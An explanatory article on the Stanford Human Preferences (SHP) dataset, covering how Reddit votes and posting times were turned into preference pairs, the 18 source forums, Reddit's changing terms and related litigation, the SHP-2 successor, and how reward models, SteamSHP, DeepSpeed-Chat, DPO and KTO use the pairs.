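# Stanford Human Preferences (SHP): a preference dataset built from Reddit votes

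## What the dataset contains and why it was made

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a public collection of 385,563 pairs of comments from Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote one another's posts and comments up or down. Both comments in a pair respond to the same post, and a label marks the one that Reddit's readers collectively appear to have preferred. The makers inferred the labels from the votes and from when each comment was posted, rather than hiring people to compare the comments. Researchers use the pairs to teach language models, the systems behind chatbots, which answers people find helpful.

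Each example in a preference dataset is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred ("chosen") and the other as not ("rejected"). *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the documentation page or "card" that accompanies the data, gives an example from askculinary, a forum for cooking questions. The post asks how to take ten pounds of raspberries apart into single seeds, because tweezers are slow. One comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and the other observes that raspberry stains on a dress fade within weeks. The pair records only a comparison, with no correct answer. The field uses comparisons when correctness can't decide between responses, as in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* example of two explanations, one clearer than the other.

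Most uses of preference pairs involve a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, until the model can predict fairly well which of two new responses people would prefer. The reward model can then replace people in scoring a language model's responses, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score high. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes its use at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The workers who rated the results preferred the best model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise treating this figure with caution.

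*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the two-stage procedure as complex and unstable. Its alternative, DPO, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods need many such pairs.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes human-labelled datasets as the gold standard for preference training, but as slow and costly to make. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that the datasets available for the final stage of training a reward model typically held thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, while public forums and edit histories could supply millions. Reddit's users had already compared a very large number of answers to real questions without being paid.

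### The 18 forums

The pairs in SHP come from 18 subreddits, or Reddit topic forums. According to the SHP card, its makers chose well-known subreddits, with at least 100,000 subscribers, where they expected posts to ask a question or give an instruction and readers to value responses for being helpful. Comments also had to have some objective basis rather than rest entirely on personal experience, which would rule out AskAmericans but not askscience.

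| Subreddit | Pairs | Share of SHP |
|---|---|---|
| askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| askculinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| askbaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| legaladvice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
| explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| askscience | 15,192 | 3.9% |
| askphilosophy | 11,592 | 3.0% |
| askhr | 9,331 | 2.4% |
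| askphysics | 8,360 | 2.2% |
| askdocs | 7,219 | 1.9% |
| askanthropology | 4,381 | 1.1% |
| askvet | 3,694 | 1.0% |
| askhistorians | 3,541 | 0.9% |
| askcarguys | 3,503 | 0.9% |
| asksocialscience | 3,041 | 0.8% |

The pairs are spread unevenly across these forums. The engineering forum supplies about twenty times as many as the social science forum, and the two cooking forums make up a quarter of the dataset. A model trained on all of SHP therefore gets many examples of what cooks and engineers upvote and very few of what readers of medical or historical answers upvote. Two of the larger forums, which together account for 19% of the pairs, fit the fourth criterion only loosely. In changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, and asksciencefiction takes questions about fictional worlds.

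SHP is split by post, with 90% of each subreddit's posts used for training, 5% for validation (checks made during development) and 5% for the final test. One post can yield many pairs, and the same comment can appear in several of them, so splitting by pair would have put test comments in the training data. Because posts yield different numbers of pairs, the resulting counts of 348,718 training, 18,436 validation and 18,409 test pairs are only roughly 90/5/5.

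### Earlier sources of preferences

When SHP appeared, the best-known open preference dataset was HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models and choose between two replies at each step. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

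In HH-RLHF, a machine wrote every reply, and each label is the judgement of one person who saw both replies together and had an instruction to follow. People wrote everything in SHP, and each label pools the votes of many readers who had no instructions. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) accounts for this when it uses a language model as a judge on SHP. It asks the model which answer readers are more likely to upvote, and warns it that people upvote what is interesting or entertaining as well as what is helpful.

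Anthropic's HH-RLHF consists of conversations with several turns, whereas an SHP example is one post and one response, which can be very long. SHP covers only helpfulness, and its makers refer anyone who wants harm labels to the half of HH-RLHF that covers harm. The SHP dataset card lists 385,000 pairs for SHP and 91,000 for HH-RLHF. The second figure looks low, because *Pref-CTRL* (2026) counts 161,000 training examples and 8,550 test examples in HH-RLHF. By that count, SHP is still about twice as large.

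Because people wrote its responses, SHP can also be used in ways that HH-RLHF cannot. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses the explainlikeimfive portion as a source of multiple human answers to the same question, and reconstructs a ranking of each question's answers from the published pairs.

Researchers had scraped that same forum before. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, collected 272,000 questions from it in order to train models to write paragraph-length explanations. They kept a question if it and at least one of its answers had a score of two or more, and used the highest-scoring answer as the model to imitate. When they checked 500 of these top answers by hand, 94.5% fully addressed the question. That is decent evidence that the top of a Reddit thread is usually worth reading, though it tells nothing about whether the second-best answer is better than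 the third, which is the sort of judgement a preference pair needs. ELI5 contains comments and scores but no pairs, and SHP's makers argue that nobody could get reliable pairs from scores alone, since early comments collect more votes simply by being seen for longer. (They credit ELI5 with three domains where Fan and colleagues used one. The version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, adds askscience and AskHistorians, as *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) records.)

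The closest forerunner of SHP also turned votes into pairs. Askell and colleagues wanted to get more out of a small amount of paid human judgement, so they added a stage called "preference model pre-training" between ordinary language-model training and the final training of the reward model. Most of the data for this stage came from votes. For Reddit, they started with Pushshift, an archive of the site's posts and comments, and kept only the subreddits they believed had the best data, several of which are also in SHP. They removed deleted comments and bots. Then they paired chains of comments under the same post that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This produced 1.1 million training pairs.

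They took 5.8 million more pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding to the nearest whole number, and adding a point if the asker accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes got −1. They paired only answers with different scores. An answer needs about twice the votes to gain one point, so answers with 30 and 33 upvotes tie and form no pair unless the asker accepted one of them.

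The extra stage helped most when paid judgements were scarcest. With 500 pairs for the final training, a mixture of Reddit, StackExchange and reverted Wikipedia vandalism noticeably raised accuracy in models above roughly a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. Results improved when Askell and colleagues split each comparison into two separate good-or-bad decisions. They thought this was probably because a model that has learned a forum's exact ranking must later unlearn it. The stage typically did more harm than good when they trained on the comparisons without also teaching the model to imitate the better text. Raw vote order was a rough guide for the tasks in their final tests, which covered summaries, common sense and ethics.

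Anthropic did not publish this data, and its method did not account for when a comment was posted. *WorldPM* (2025) later used much the same method on StackExchange, Reddit and the question site Quora, pairing responses by their net votes. SHP used Reddit on a smaller scale but more ambitiously, because its makers offered the pairs for training the reward model itself and let anyone download them.

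### Authorship and the 2022 paper

The SHP card lists Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi (Chenyu) Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky as the dataset's creators. In *Predicting Helpful Responses*, Stevens places the team at Stanford University and the University of Washington. According to the card, anyone who uses the data should cite *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Of that paper's authors, only Ethayarajh is also listed as a creator of SHP.

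That paper measures how hard a dataset is for a given family of models, V. If someone encrypts the sentences in a dataset of film reviews, the text still determines whether each review is favourable, but a model can no longer work it out. V-usable information is the part of the information that V can use, and a dataset is harder when it contains less of it. The paper applies the measure to datasets for logical inference, grammar and hate speech, and does not discuss SHP.

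A reader who couldn't find SHP discussed in the cited paper asked about it on Hugging Face, in a thread titled *Any Discussion in the original paper*. Ethayarajh replied that the dataset came after the paper and applied its methods: the team measured how much a model could learn from raw vote comparisons, and designed SHP's filters around what they found. The paper is therefore cited for its methods. The citation has also led to wrong dates for SHP in the literature. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, lists it under ICML 2022. That conference took place in July 2022, but SHP's cutoff for posts is the end of that year, and its makers last updated the licence text on 1 March 2023.

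### Reddit's terms

The makers state in that licence text that they scraped Reddit in accordance with the terms of its API, the interface through which programs fetch data from the site, and that they had no contact or written agreement with the company. Under those terms, as quoted on the SHP card, users own what they write, and Reddit passes on a revocable licence to "copy and display" it. The licence doesn't mention training a model or obviously cover it. The makers point out that others, including ELI5 and Anthropic, had done the same, which shows that the practice was common but not that it was permitted. They decline responsibility for whatever people do with the data.

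Reddit closed the gap within weeks, announcing in April 2023 that it would charge large companies for access and stop them from harvesting its users' conversations to train chatbots (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder quotes the new API terms, which forbid using people's content to train an AI model "without the express permission of rightsholders". If users own their comments, the rightsholders are hundreds of thousands of commenters, and no research group could realistically ask them all. The Decoder adds that Reddit's own FAQ requires the company's permission.

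SHP's makers acknowledged the change in July 2023, in the licence text for SHP-2, a larger successor that adds StackExchange data. They based their use of the Reddit data on a "historical version" of Reddit's terms, quoted the newer wording that withholds permission for AI training, and noted that the legality of training on public data varies by country. The StackExchange data has a clearer legal basis because the site publishes its content under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution and on the same terms.

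Reddit sued Anthropic over this kind of data in June 2025, and its complaint cites the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, according to Fortune (2025). FindLaw reports that Reddit's lawyers quote the sentence in which the researchers describe the benefit of training on preference data from Reddit comments. In September 2026, Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and refused to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026). The ruling concerned which court should hear the case, and Reddit has yet to prove its claims. SHP's makers are not defendants, but a judgement on whether Reddit's terms bind those who scrape it would also be relevant to their dataset.

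## How a preference is inferred from votes and posting times

Before the makers could compare votes and posting times, they had to choose which posts and comments to collect.

### Collecting posts and comments

Reddit makes it very difficult to retrieve more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts, according to *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*. The makers therefore started with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to look for the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave them up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit. The sample leans towards posts that scored exceptionally well and others on the same topics.

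The makers then kept only text posts, not links to other pages, that dated from before 2023 and had a score of at least 10. They excluded adult content, edited posts, and posts by moderators or deleted users. A comment had to reply directly to the post and have a score of at least 2. SHP's scores are upvotes minus downvotes plus one, so a comment needed at least one net upvote. The makers also dropped comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who wrote the post.

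Some odd pairs pass these filters. The ban on edits covers posts but not comments. In Hugging Face's *SHP filtered MMPO*, a filtered copy of SHP's test pairs, the preferred answer to a question about how crusaders found clean water includes an edit responding to readers' disagreement. Some of the votes behind its score of 290 may have come from people who read an earlier version. An askscience post in the same data invites readers to question a scientist who studies meteorites. Both responses to it are questions, so the pair records which question readers liked more.

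The makers also took no more than 50 comments from any post. A few posts attract a huge number of comments, and *n* comments can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty comments can form at most 1,225 pairs, whereas 500 could form 124,750, nearly a third of the size of SHP. Posts yield far fewer pairs than the maximum because both comments must pass the filters and the pair must satisfy the timing rule.

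The makers changed the text very little. They joined each post's title to its body, spelled out forum abbreviations (such as "CMV" for "Change my view that") and replaced hyperlinks with their link text. They kept web addresses that commenters had typed out.

### The pairing rule

A comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it. If *n* people see a comment and it gains *q* net upvotes per reader on average, its score is *v* = *q* × *n*. SHP's creators want to know which of two comments has the higher *q*, but Reddit shows only *v*.

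If the earlier comment has the higher score, its longer exposure alone might explain the lead. If the later comment has the higher score, its *q* must be higher, provided that it had no more readers than the earlier one. SHP therefore includes a pair only when the later comment has the higher score, and labels that comment as preferred.

DagsHub, a site that hosts a copy of the dataset, shows the raspberry example with all its fields. The comment recommending Pectinex has a score of 340 and the one about stains has 166, so the score ratio (the preferred comment's score divided by the other's) is about 2.05. The stain comment was posted at 16:48:30 UTC on 13 November 2021, and the Pectinex comment two seconds later. Because the later comment has the higher score, the pair qualifies and the Pectinex comment is preferred. It is comment A in this row, so the label is 1. The makers randomised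 the order of the comments so that roughly half of the labels are 1 and half are 0. Otherwise a model could learn to pick the first comment regardless of content.

The SHP card contradicts itself about which comment must come first. Its list of selection criteria requires the preferred comment to have come "no later than" the other, which would exclude the raspberry pair. But its introduction gives the opposite rule, and it defines the time-gap field as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment follows the other. Stevens, describing the dataset in March 2023, also understood the preferred response to be the later one. In more than forty rows from *SHP filtered MMPO* and from a copy of the training data on Hugging Face, the preferred comment is always the later one. The list should almost certainly read "no earlier than". Anyone who rebuilt SHP from the list as written would collect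 the pairs that its makers meant to leave out.

### What the rule discards

The training data on Hugging Face include many pairs from one askacademia post, a complaint about professors who praise students for exceeding the time limit on presentations. Nineteen of its comments appear in the first rows, and they could form 171 pairs. Applying the rule to their scores and timestamps keeps 51 of these. The rule discards 24 because the scores are tied and 96, almost twice as many as it keeps, because the earlier comment has the higher score.

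The highest-scoring of the 19 comments, with a score of 17, comes from someone who warns students as their time runs out and then cuts them off. Only one comment was posted before it, so it can be preferred in only one pair. A later comment with a score of 7 is preferred in six, so the dataset contains more evidence in favour of the lower-scoring comment. Less than three minutes after the 17-point comment, someone posted "Profs can be oblivious? What's new!", which has a score of 5. Such a short head start seems unlikely to explain the whole 12-point difference, but the rule discards this pair too.

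Under any post, the first comment can only be the rejected one, and the last can only be the preferred one. An excellent first answer therefore appears in SHP only if a later comment outscored it, and then only as the rejected comment. The preferred comment in a pair is also always the later one. Reward models don't normally see the timestamps, but they might pick up on signs in the text that a comment came later, such as a reference to earlier answers.

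Users can undo part of this loss because every row includes both scores and both timestamps. They could rebuild all 96 discarded askacademia pairs and decide which to trust, but they cannot recover comments that appear in no published pair.

Later descriptions of SHP don't always mention posting times. A catalogue entry credited to Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2025), *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*, describes the preferences as extracted from accumulated upvotes and downvotes. A reader of that entry would reasonably assume that any two comments with different scores can form a pair, and that the top answer in a thread usually appears as the preferred one.

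### When the later comment has more readers

The inference depends on the earlier comment having had at least as many readers as the later one, which being posted first doesn't guarantee. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* that sites such as Reddit use votes and replies to decide what to display, highlight and hide. A comment that gains votes can move up the page, where more people see it and can vote for it.

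Suppose two comments are equally good, and each gets an upvote from one in ten of its readers. In the first few minutes, the earlier comment happens to get one upvote and the later one gets two, so the later one moves to the top. A thousand more people then open the thread and read the top comment, but only 300 scroll down to the other. The later comment gains about 100 more upvotes and the earlier one about 30, so their final scores are 103 and 32. SHP would record this as a clear preference for the later comment, with a score ratio above 3, although readers liked the two equally.

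Ranking can also make the inference more reliable. If the earlier comment was at the top of the page for hours and the later one still overtook it, the later one did so with fewer readers for much of that time. The inference is least reliable when two comments are posted close together, since either could take the lead by luck. The two-second gap in the raspberry pair gave the stain comment no meaningful head start, so the timing adds almost no evidence beyond the scores.

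One pair in Hugging Face's filtered test data looks like a case of this amplification. A user on explainlikeimfive asked how people can still see depth with one eye closed. One comment answered that they can't really. A fuller one, posted 139 seconds later, explained that the brain also uses movement and the expected size of objects. The first has a score of 35 and the second 3,264. The second is clearly the better explanation, so the label is probably right. But it is hard to believe that a typical reader was 93 times as likely to upvote it. Its position on the page probably accounts for much of the ratio.

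Long gaps cause a different problem. The longest in the same data is about six and a half days, between two answers to a question about preparing for engineering interviews. The later answer, which recommends a website its author helped build, scored 3 and the earlier one scored 2. The later answer may well have had fewer readers, but the label depends on a difference of one vote, and people who find a week-old thread may differ from those who saw it on the first day. SHP sets no maximum time gap and no minimum score difference. A pair from askacademia with scores of 54 and 52 counts as a preference just as the raspberry pair does, although users can filter by score ratio before training.

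### DialogRPT's one-hour window

Gao and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, had already dealt with the same problem differently. To help a chatbot choose engaging replies, they trained a set of models, DialogRPT, to predict which of two Reddit comments got more feedback. They measured feedback by the number of direct replies, the length of the longest conversation that followed, and upvotes minus downvotes. They found that all three depended heavily on when a comment was posted, with early comments getting more feedback.

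They therefore compared two replies only if both answered the same post or comment and were written within an hour of each other. The reply with more feedback also had to lead by a set margin, both in absolute terms and by rank. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could be the worse member of a pair but never the better one. Reddit data from 2011 and 2012 gave them about 41 million training pairs based on votes, over a hundred times as many as SHP has.

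DialogRPT's method lets an earlier comment win if its head start was short. The 17-point comment about presentations came almost two hours after the one comment it beats in SHP, so DialogRPT's window would exclude that pair. Two other comments, with scores of 5 and 6, followed within the next hour. DialogRPT could pair the 17-point comment with each of them if its margin allowed, whereas SHP discards both pairs.

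Each method avoids an error that the other allows. Under DialogRPT's rule, the winning comment may have been posted almost an hour before the other, which can be a large advantage at the start of a busy thread. Under SHP's rule, the earlier comment can never win, but the two comments can be posted any length of time apart. Neither method measures how many people saw each comment. Because SHP publishes the time gaps, a user can also apply DialogRPT's one-hour window to SHP's pairs, though this leaves a smaller dataset.

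DialogRPT's vote model picked the comment with more net upvotes in 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A method based only on length scored 53.1%, and one that averaged the usual success of each word scored 57.1%. The text evidently contains some information about which comment will get more net upvotes, but that alone doesn't prove that the window removed the effects of exposure.

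Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their pairing rules might not remove all differences in visibility, so they also ran a controlled test in which five people judged each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. The three feedback models combined matched the judges' choices 62.9% of the time, and adding a model that estimates how human a reply sounds raised this to 79.2%. The lower figure is more relevant to judging Reddit feedback, and it suggests a real but modest link between that feedback and what people choose when no votes are involved.

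### SHP-2

SHP-2, the successor to SHP, applies the same timing rule to far more forums. HackMD's *SHP-2*, a copy of part of the dataset's documentation, lists 4.8 million pairs, about twelve times as many as in SHP, from 70 subreddits and 59 StackExchange sites. Kawin Ethayarajh and Heidi Zhang prepared the Reddit data, and Ethayarajh and Shabnam Behzad prepared the StackExchange data. Dan Jurafsky and Yizhong Wang, who helped create SHP, advised on the construction. According to the file history in Hugging Face's *SHP-2* (2023), Zhang uploaded the full StackExchange data on 14 July 2023 and later changed the files so that the Reddit and StackExchange data use the same field names.

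The new subreddits range from techsupport and webdev to crochet and espresso. Several, including moviesuggestions and booksuggestions, ask for recommendations, which fits poorly with the makers' criterion that responses should have some objective basis. The Reddit thresholds are the same as in SHP, but those for StackExchange are mostly looser:

| Rule in SHP-2 | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
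| Minimum subscribers | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Minimum post score | 10 | 5 |
| Response score | At least 2 | Anything except 0 |
| Edited posts | Excluded | Allowed if the edit came before the responses |
| Responses taken per post | Up to 50 | No limit |

The makers use lower thresholds for StackExchange because they believe its stricter moderation gives the same quality of data as Reddit with higher ones. They removed the limit on responses because StackExchange posts attract fewer of them. They accept answers with negative scores because they think StackExchange users probably downvote answers for being wrong rather than toxic, and a model can learn something useful from wrong answers. This is plausible for technical sites, but the makers offer no measurements to support it.

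Negative scores undermine the timing rule, because longer exposure tends to raise a good answer's score but lower a bad one's. Suppose 100 people see an earlier answer and leave it at −4, while only ten see a later one and leave it at −1. The later answer has the higher score, so SHP-2's rule labels it as preferred, even though it lost one vote per ten readers and the earlier answer lost only one per 25. When both scores are negative, the later answer may score higher just because fewer people have seen it. This problem doesn't arise when the earlier answer's score is negative and the later one's is positive, since a difference in the number of readers can't turn net disapproval into net approval.

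The score ratio also becomes unreliable when a score is negative. SHP-2's documentation still defines it as the preferred response's score divided by the other's, and still lists its minimum as 1. That holds when both scores are positive, as in the StackExchange example on HackMD, where scores of 5 and 2 give a ratio of 2.5. But scores of 50 and −1 give a ratio of −50, and scores of −1 and −4 give 0.25. A filter that keeps only ratios of 2 or more would remove every pair with a negative score, although the makers relaxed their thresholds to include those pairs. A filter for weak preferences, with ratios below 1.5, would wrongly include the pair with scores of 50 and −1.

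Even among positive scores, the same votes give different ratios on the two sites, because only Reddit scores include the extra point. Two net upvotes against one give a ratio of 1.5 on Reddit (3 divided by 2) and 2 on StackExchange, so a cut-off of 2 would drop the Reddit pair and keep the StackExchange pair. When filtering SHP-2 by strength of preference, it is therefore safer to use the two scores themselves and treat the sites separately.

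## Training reward models and language models on the pairs

SHP's creators published advice on preparing the pairs, most of it about which pairs to leave out. They followed this advice when they trained two preference models, called SteamSHP.

### Preparing the pairs

*Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* reports that the model's error did not converge when training on inputs of more than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). It recommends shortening the post, but not the comments, until the whole input fits, and skipping the pair if it is still too long. The comments should stay whole because the model has to compare them. A cooking question usually makes sense without its last paragraph, but the votes for an answer may depend on how it ends.

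The makers also suggest keeping only pairs that meet a minimum score ratio, such as 2, because these give a stronger signal. A pair with scores of 54 and 52 could easily have been ranked the other way, so a model trained on it may learn noise. But the threshold is crude. It keeps a pair with scores of 4 and 2, which represent three net upvotes against one, and drops a pair with scores of 300 and 160.

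Limiting the number of pairs per post (to five, for SteamSHP) stops busy threads from dominating the training data. The askacademia thread about overlong presentations yields 51 pairs from 19 comments, so each comment appears in more than five pairs on average. A model trained on all of them could start to memorise the comments instead of learning what makes one better than another. For the same reason, the makers recommend training for few epochs (passes through the data). They cite OpenAI's paper on its earlier InstructGPT model, which suggests training reward models for a single epoch.

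One model was trained on all the pairs from the askculinary forum. Another was trained with both filters applied, using only pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and no more than five pairs per post. The second model predicted weak preferences (test pairs with ratios below 3.5) more accurately, even though it had seen no pairs with ratios below 2 in training. It did no worse on the other test pairs.

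Strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, so a model's accuracy depends partly on the mix of score ratios in the test data. The dataset's makers therefore recommend plotting accuracy against score ratio. They also warn that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one, as when a model trained on cooking posts is tested on questions about cars.

### How much the filters remove

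Several people have published filtered copies of SHP on Hugging Face. transZ's *shp* follows the version in RLHFlow, an open-source project for preference training, and includes the filtering code. The code keeps a pair only if the ratio of its scores is above 2, so it discards a pair with scores of 4 and 2. It then takes the first five remaining pairs for each post, rather than the five with the highest ratios. Majkutewicz's *SHP-binarized* follows the procedure in HALOs, a code library for several preference-training methods.

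| Version | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SHP as published | 348,718 | 18,409 |
| Majkutewicz | 99,717 | 10,454 |
| transZ | None | 5,152 |

The transZ version keeps 28% of the test pairs. Majkutewicz's keeps 57% of the test pairs but only 29% of the training pairs, as expected if the ratio threshold applied to both sets and the limit of five applied only to training. If so, the threshold roughly halves the training data, and the limit roughly halves what remains. Two models tested on "SHP" may therefore have been tested on quite different sets of pairs. The transZ test set is easier because it contains no weak preferences.

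### The reward-model loss

Let R(x, y) be the reward that a model gives to a response y to a prompt x. The usual training method takes the difference between two responses' rewards and converts it into the probability that people prefer the first, using the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

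Suppose the model gives the chosen comment a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that the chosen comment is preferred, and a loss of 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which raises the rewards of chosen comments relative to rejected ones.

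The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss, so training does not give a reward of 1.2 a fixed meaning or make rewards comparable between prompts. The formula also contains no vote counts, so narrow wins count as much as wide ones. This is another reason to filter the pairs by score ratio before training.

### SteamSHP

SteamSHP instead reads the post and both responses together and outputs A or B to indicate the better one. Its makers built it from FLAN-T5, a family of Google models trained to follow instructions, and trained it on SHP and the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large* describes the smaller version, with 780 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL* describes the larger one, with 3 billion.

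Both models trained on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples, after the makers applied the ratio, per-post and length filters. They kept all of the Anthropic pairs, about 43,000, so at least 80,000 of the examples used came from SHP. That is roughly a quarter of SHP's training pairs.

The smaller model picked the preferred response in 72.0% of test pairs and the larger one in 72.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Quadrupling the model's size raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so size was probably not the main obstacle. Some of the remaining errors may be pairs in which the votes showed no clear preference. Plotting accuracy against score ratio, as the makers recommend, would help to settle this, but both model cards break accuracy down only by domain.

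| Test data | SteamSHP-Large | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|
| askbaking | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| askphilosophy | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| changemyview | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| askengineers | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| askculinary | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| askphysics | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| legaladvice | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| asksocialscience | 82.3% | 73.1% |

Preferences were not easier to predict in forums with more data. Askbaking is the third-largest forum in SHP but has the lowest accuracy, while legaladvice has half as many pairs and one of the highest accuracies.

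On asksocialscience, the larger model unexpectedly scores nine points lower than the smaller one. The reported percentages fit only one number of test pairs, 130, of which the smaller model got 107 right and the larger one 95. That 12-pair difference is too small to support a conclusion about model size. The length limit excluded 10% of examples across all the test data, but the same arithmetic shows that it excluded 58 of 188 (31%) in asksocialscience and 61 of 164 (37%) in askhistorians. SteamSHP's accuracy on askhistorians is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the long, carefully sourced answers for which that forum is known.

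Some of the figures may also be wrong. The two models have the same accuracy to four decimal places in four of the 19 domains, including askculinary and HH-RLHF, which each have over 2,000 test pairs before the length limit is applied. One such match could be chance, but four suggest that someone copied numbers from one card to the other.

SteamSHP takes two responses as input, but RLHF needs a reward for a single response. To get one, the makers enter the response as A and a full stop as B, then use the probability of the answer "A" as the reward. Because almost any response is better than a full stop, the probabilities mostly lie between 0.8 and 1, and the makers suggest rescaling them. Scoring two responses separately in this way and choosing the higher one is only about half a percentage point less accurate than showing the model both together.

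### DeepSpeed-Chat

A reward model is only one part of RLHF, and researchers without a large engineering team needed software for the rest. Microsoft released one such package, which Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, describe. It follows InstructGPT's three stages:

1. The language model learns to imitate selected human responses.
2. A second, usually smaller model learns from comparisons to predict rewards.
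3. The language model writes its own responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

The second stage takes by far the least time. In one example from Yao and colleagues, with a language model of 13 billion parameters and a reward model of 350 million, this stage took 15 minutes of the 13.6-hour total.

DeepSpeed-Chat can blend several datasets and divide them among its training stages. zen-E's *OPT-350m reward model by DeepSpeed-Chat* includes a training command that lists SHP as one of six datasets and splits them among three stages in the proportions 2, 4 and 4. That split would send about 70,000 of SHP's training pairs to the first stage and 139,000 to each of the others. The first stage uses only the chosen response in each pair, so the comments Reddit users preferred serve as examples of how to write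 as well as evidence of what people like.

The command limits each sequence to 512 tokens but has no setting for score ratio or pairs per post. If the software shortens long sequences from the end, it keeps the post and cuts the comment, which is the opposite of what SHP's makers advise.

In the second stage, each pair becomes two texts, the post followed by the chosen comment and the post followed by the rejected one. According to a code walkthrough on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the model gives a reward at every token. The software compares the two texts' rewards position by position, from where the texts first differ to the end of the longer one, and averages the loss. When the trained model is used to score a response, only the reward at the last non-padding token counts.

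The rewards that zen-E lists for sample answers show that a high reward does not guarantee accuracy. The highest, 24.0, went to an answer that describes a telescope as a device for observers in Earth's orbit. An answer naming John F. Kennedy as president in 1955 (it was Dwight Eisenhower) got 3.5, and a mostly reasonable one about Shakespeare got 0.06. Training fixes only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt, so these scores cannot be used to rank the telescope answer above the Shakespeare one. The model was trained on six datasets, so its errors cannot all be attributed to SHP.

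### Training the language model directly

DPO skips the second stage. It starts from the goal that PPO pursues, which is to earn high rewards without moving too far from the original model. The best possible solution to that problem implies a reward for every response: β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become than it was under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Because both responses in a pair share a prompt, the extra term cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes

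loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)])

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original.

With β = 0.1, if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen comment by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the implied rewards are 0.5 and −0.3. Their difference is again 0.8, so the loss is 0.37, as in the earlier example.

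The loss can be low even when the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected comment. For example, if training raises the chosen comment's log-probability from −120 to −115 and lowers the rejected comment's from −100 to −103, the model is still far more likely to write the rejected comment. In practice, widely used preference-tuned models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, including SHP.

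The original DPO code can load SHP and drops pairs with a score ratio below 2. HALOs also supports Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Jurafsky and others introduced in 2024. KTO doesn't need pairs. It trains on single responses labelled as desirable or undesirable, so an SHP pair supplies one of each. This loses some information, since the rejected Reddit comment may still be a good answer. The KTO team trained its models on a mixture of SHP, HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant data, so the results don't isolate SHP's contribution.

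### Using the vote counts

Filtering by score ratio treats a pair as either fully reliable or useless. Some methods try to use the size of the lead instead. Vote-based preference optimization (VPO), a 2024 variant of DPO, turns the two vote counts into a target probability by adding a small constant to each and taking the chosen comment's share of the total. For the raspberry pair, with scores of 340 and 166 and a constant of 1, the target is 341/508, or 0.67. DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference in implied rewards grows, but VPO's loss is lowest when the difference is about 0.71, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67.

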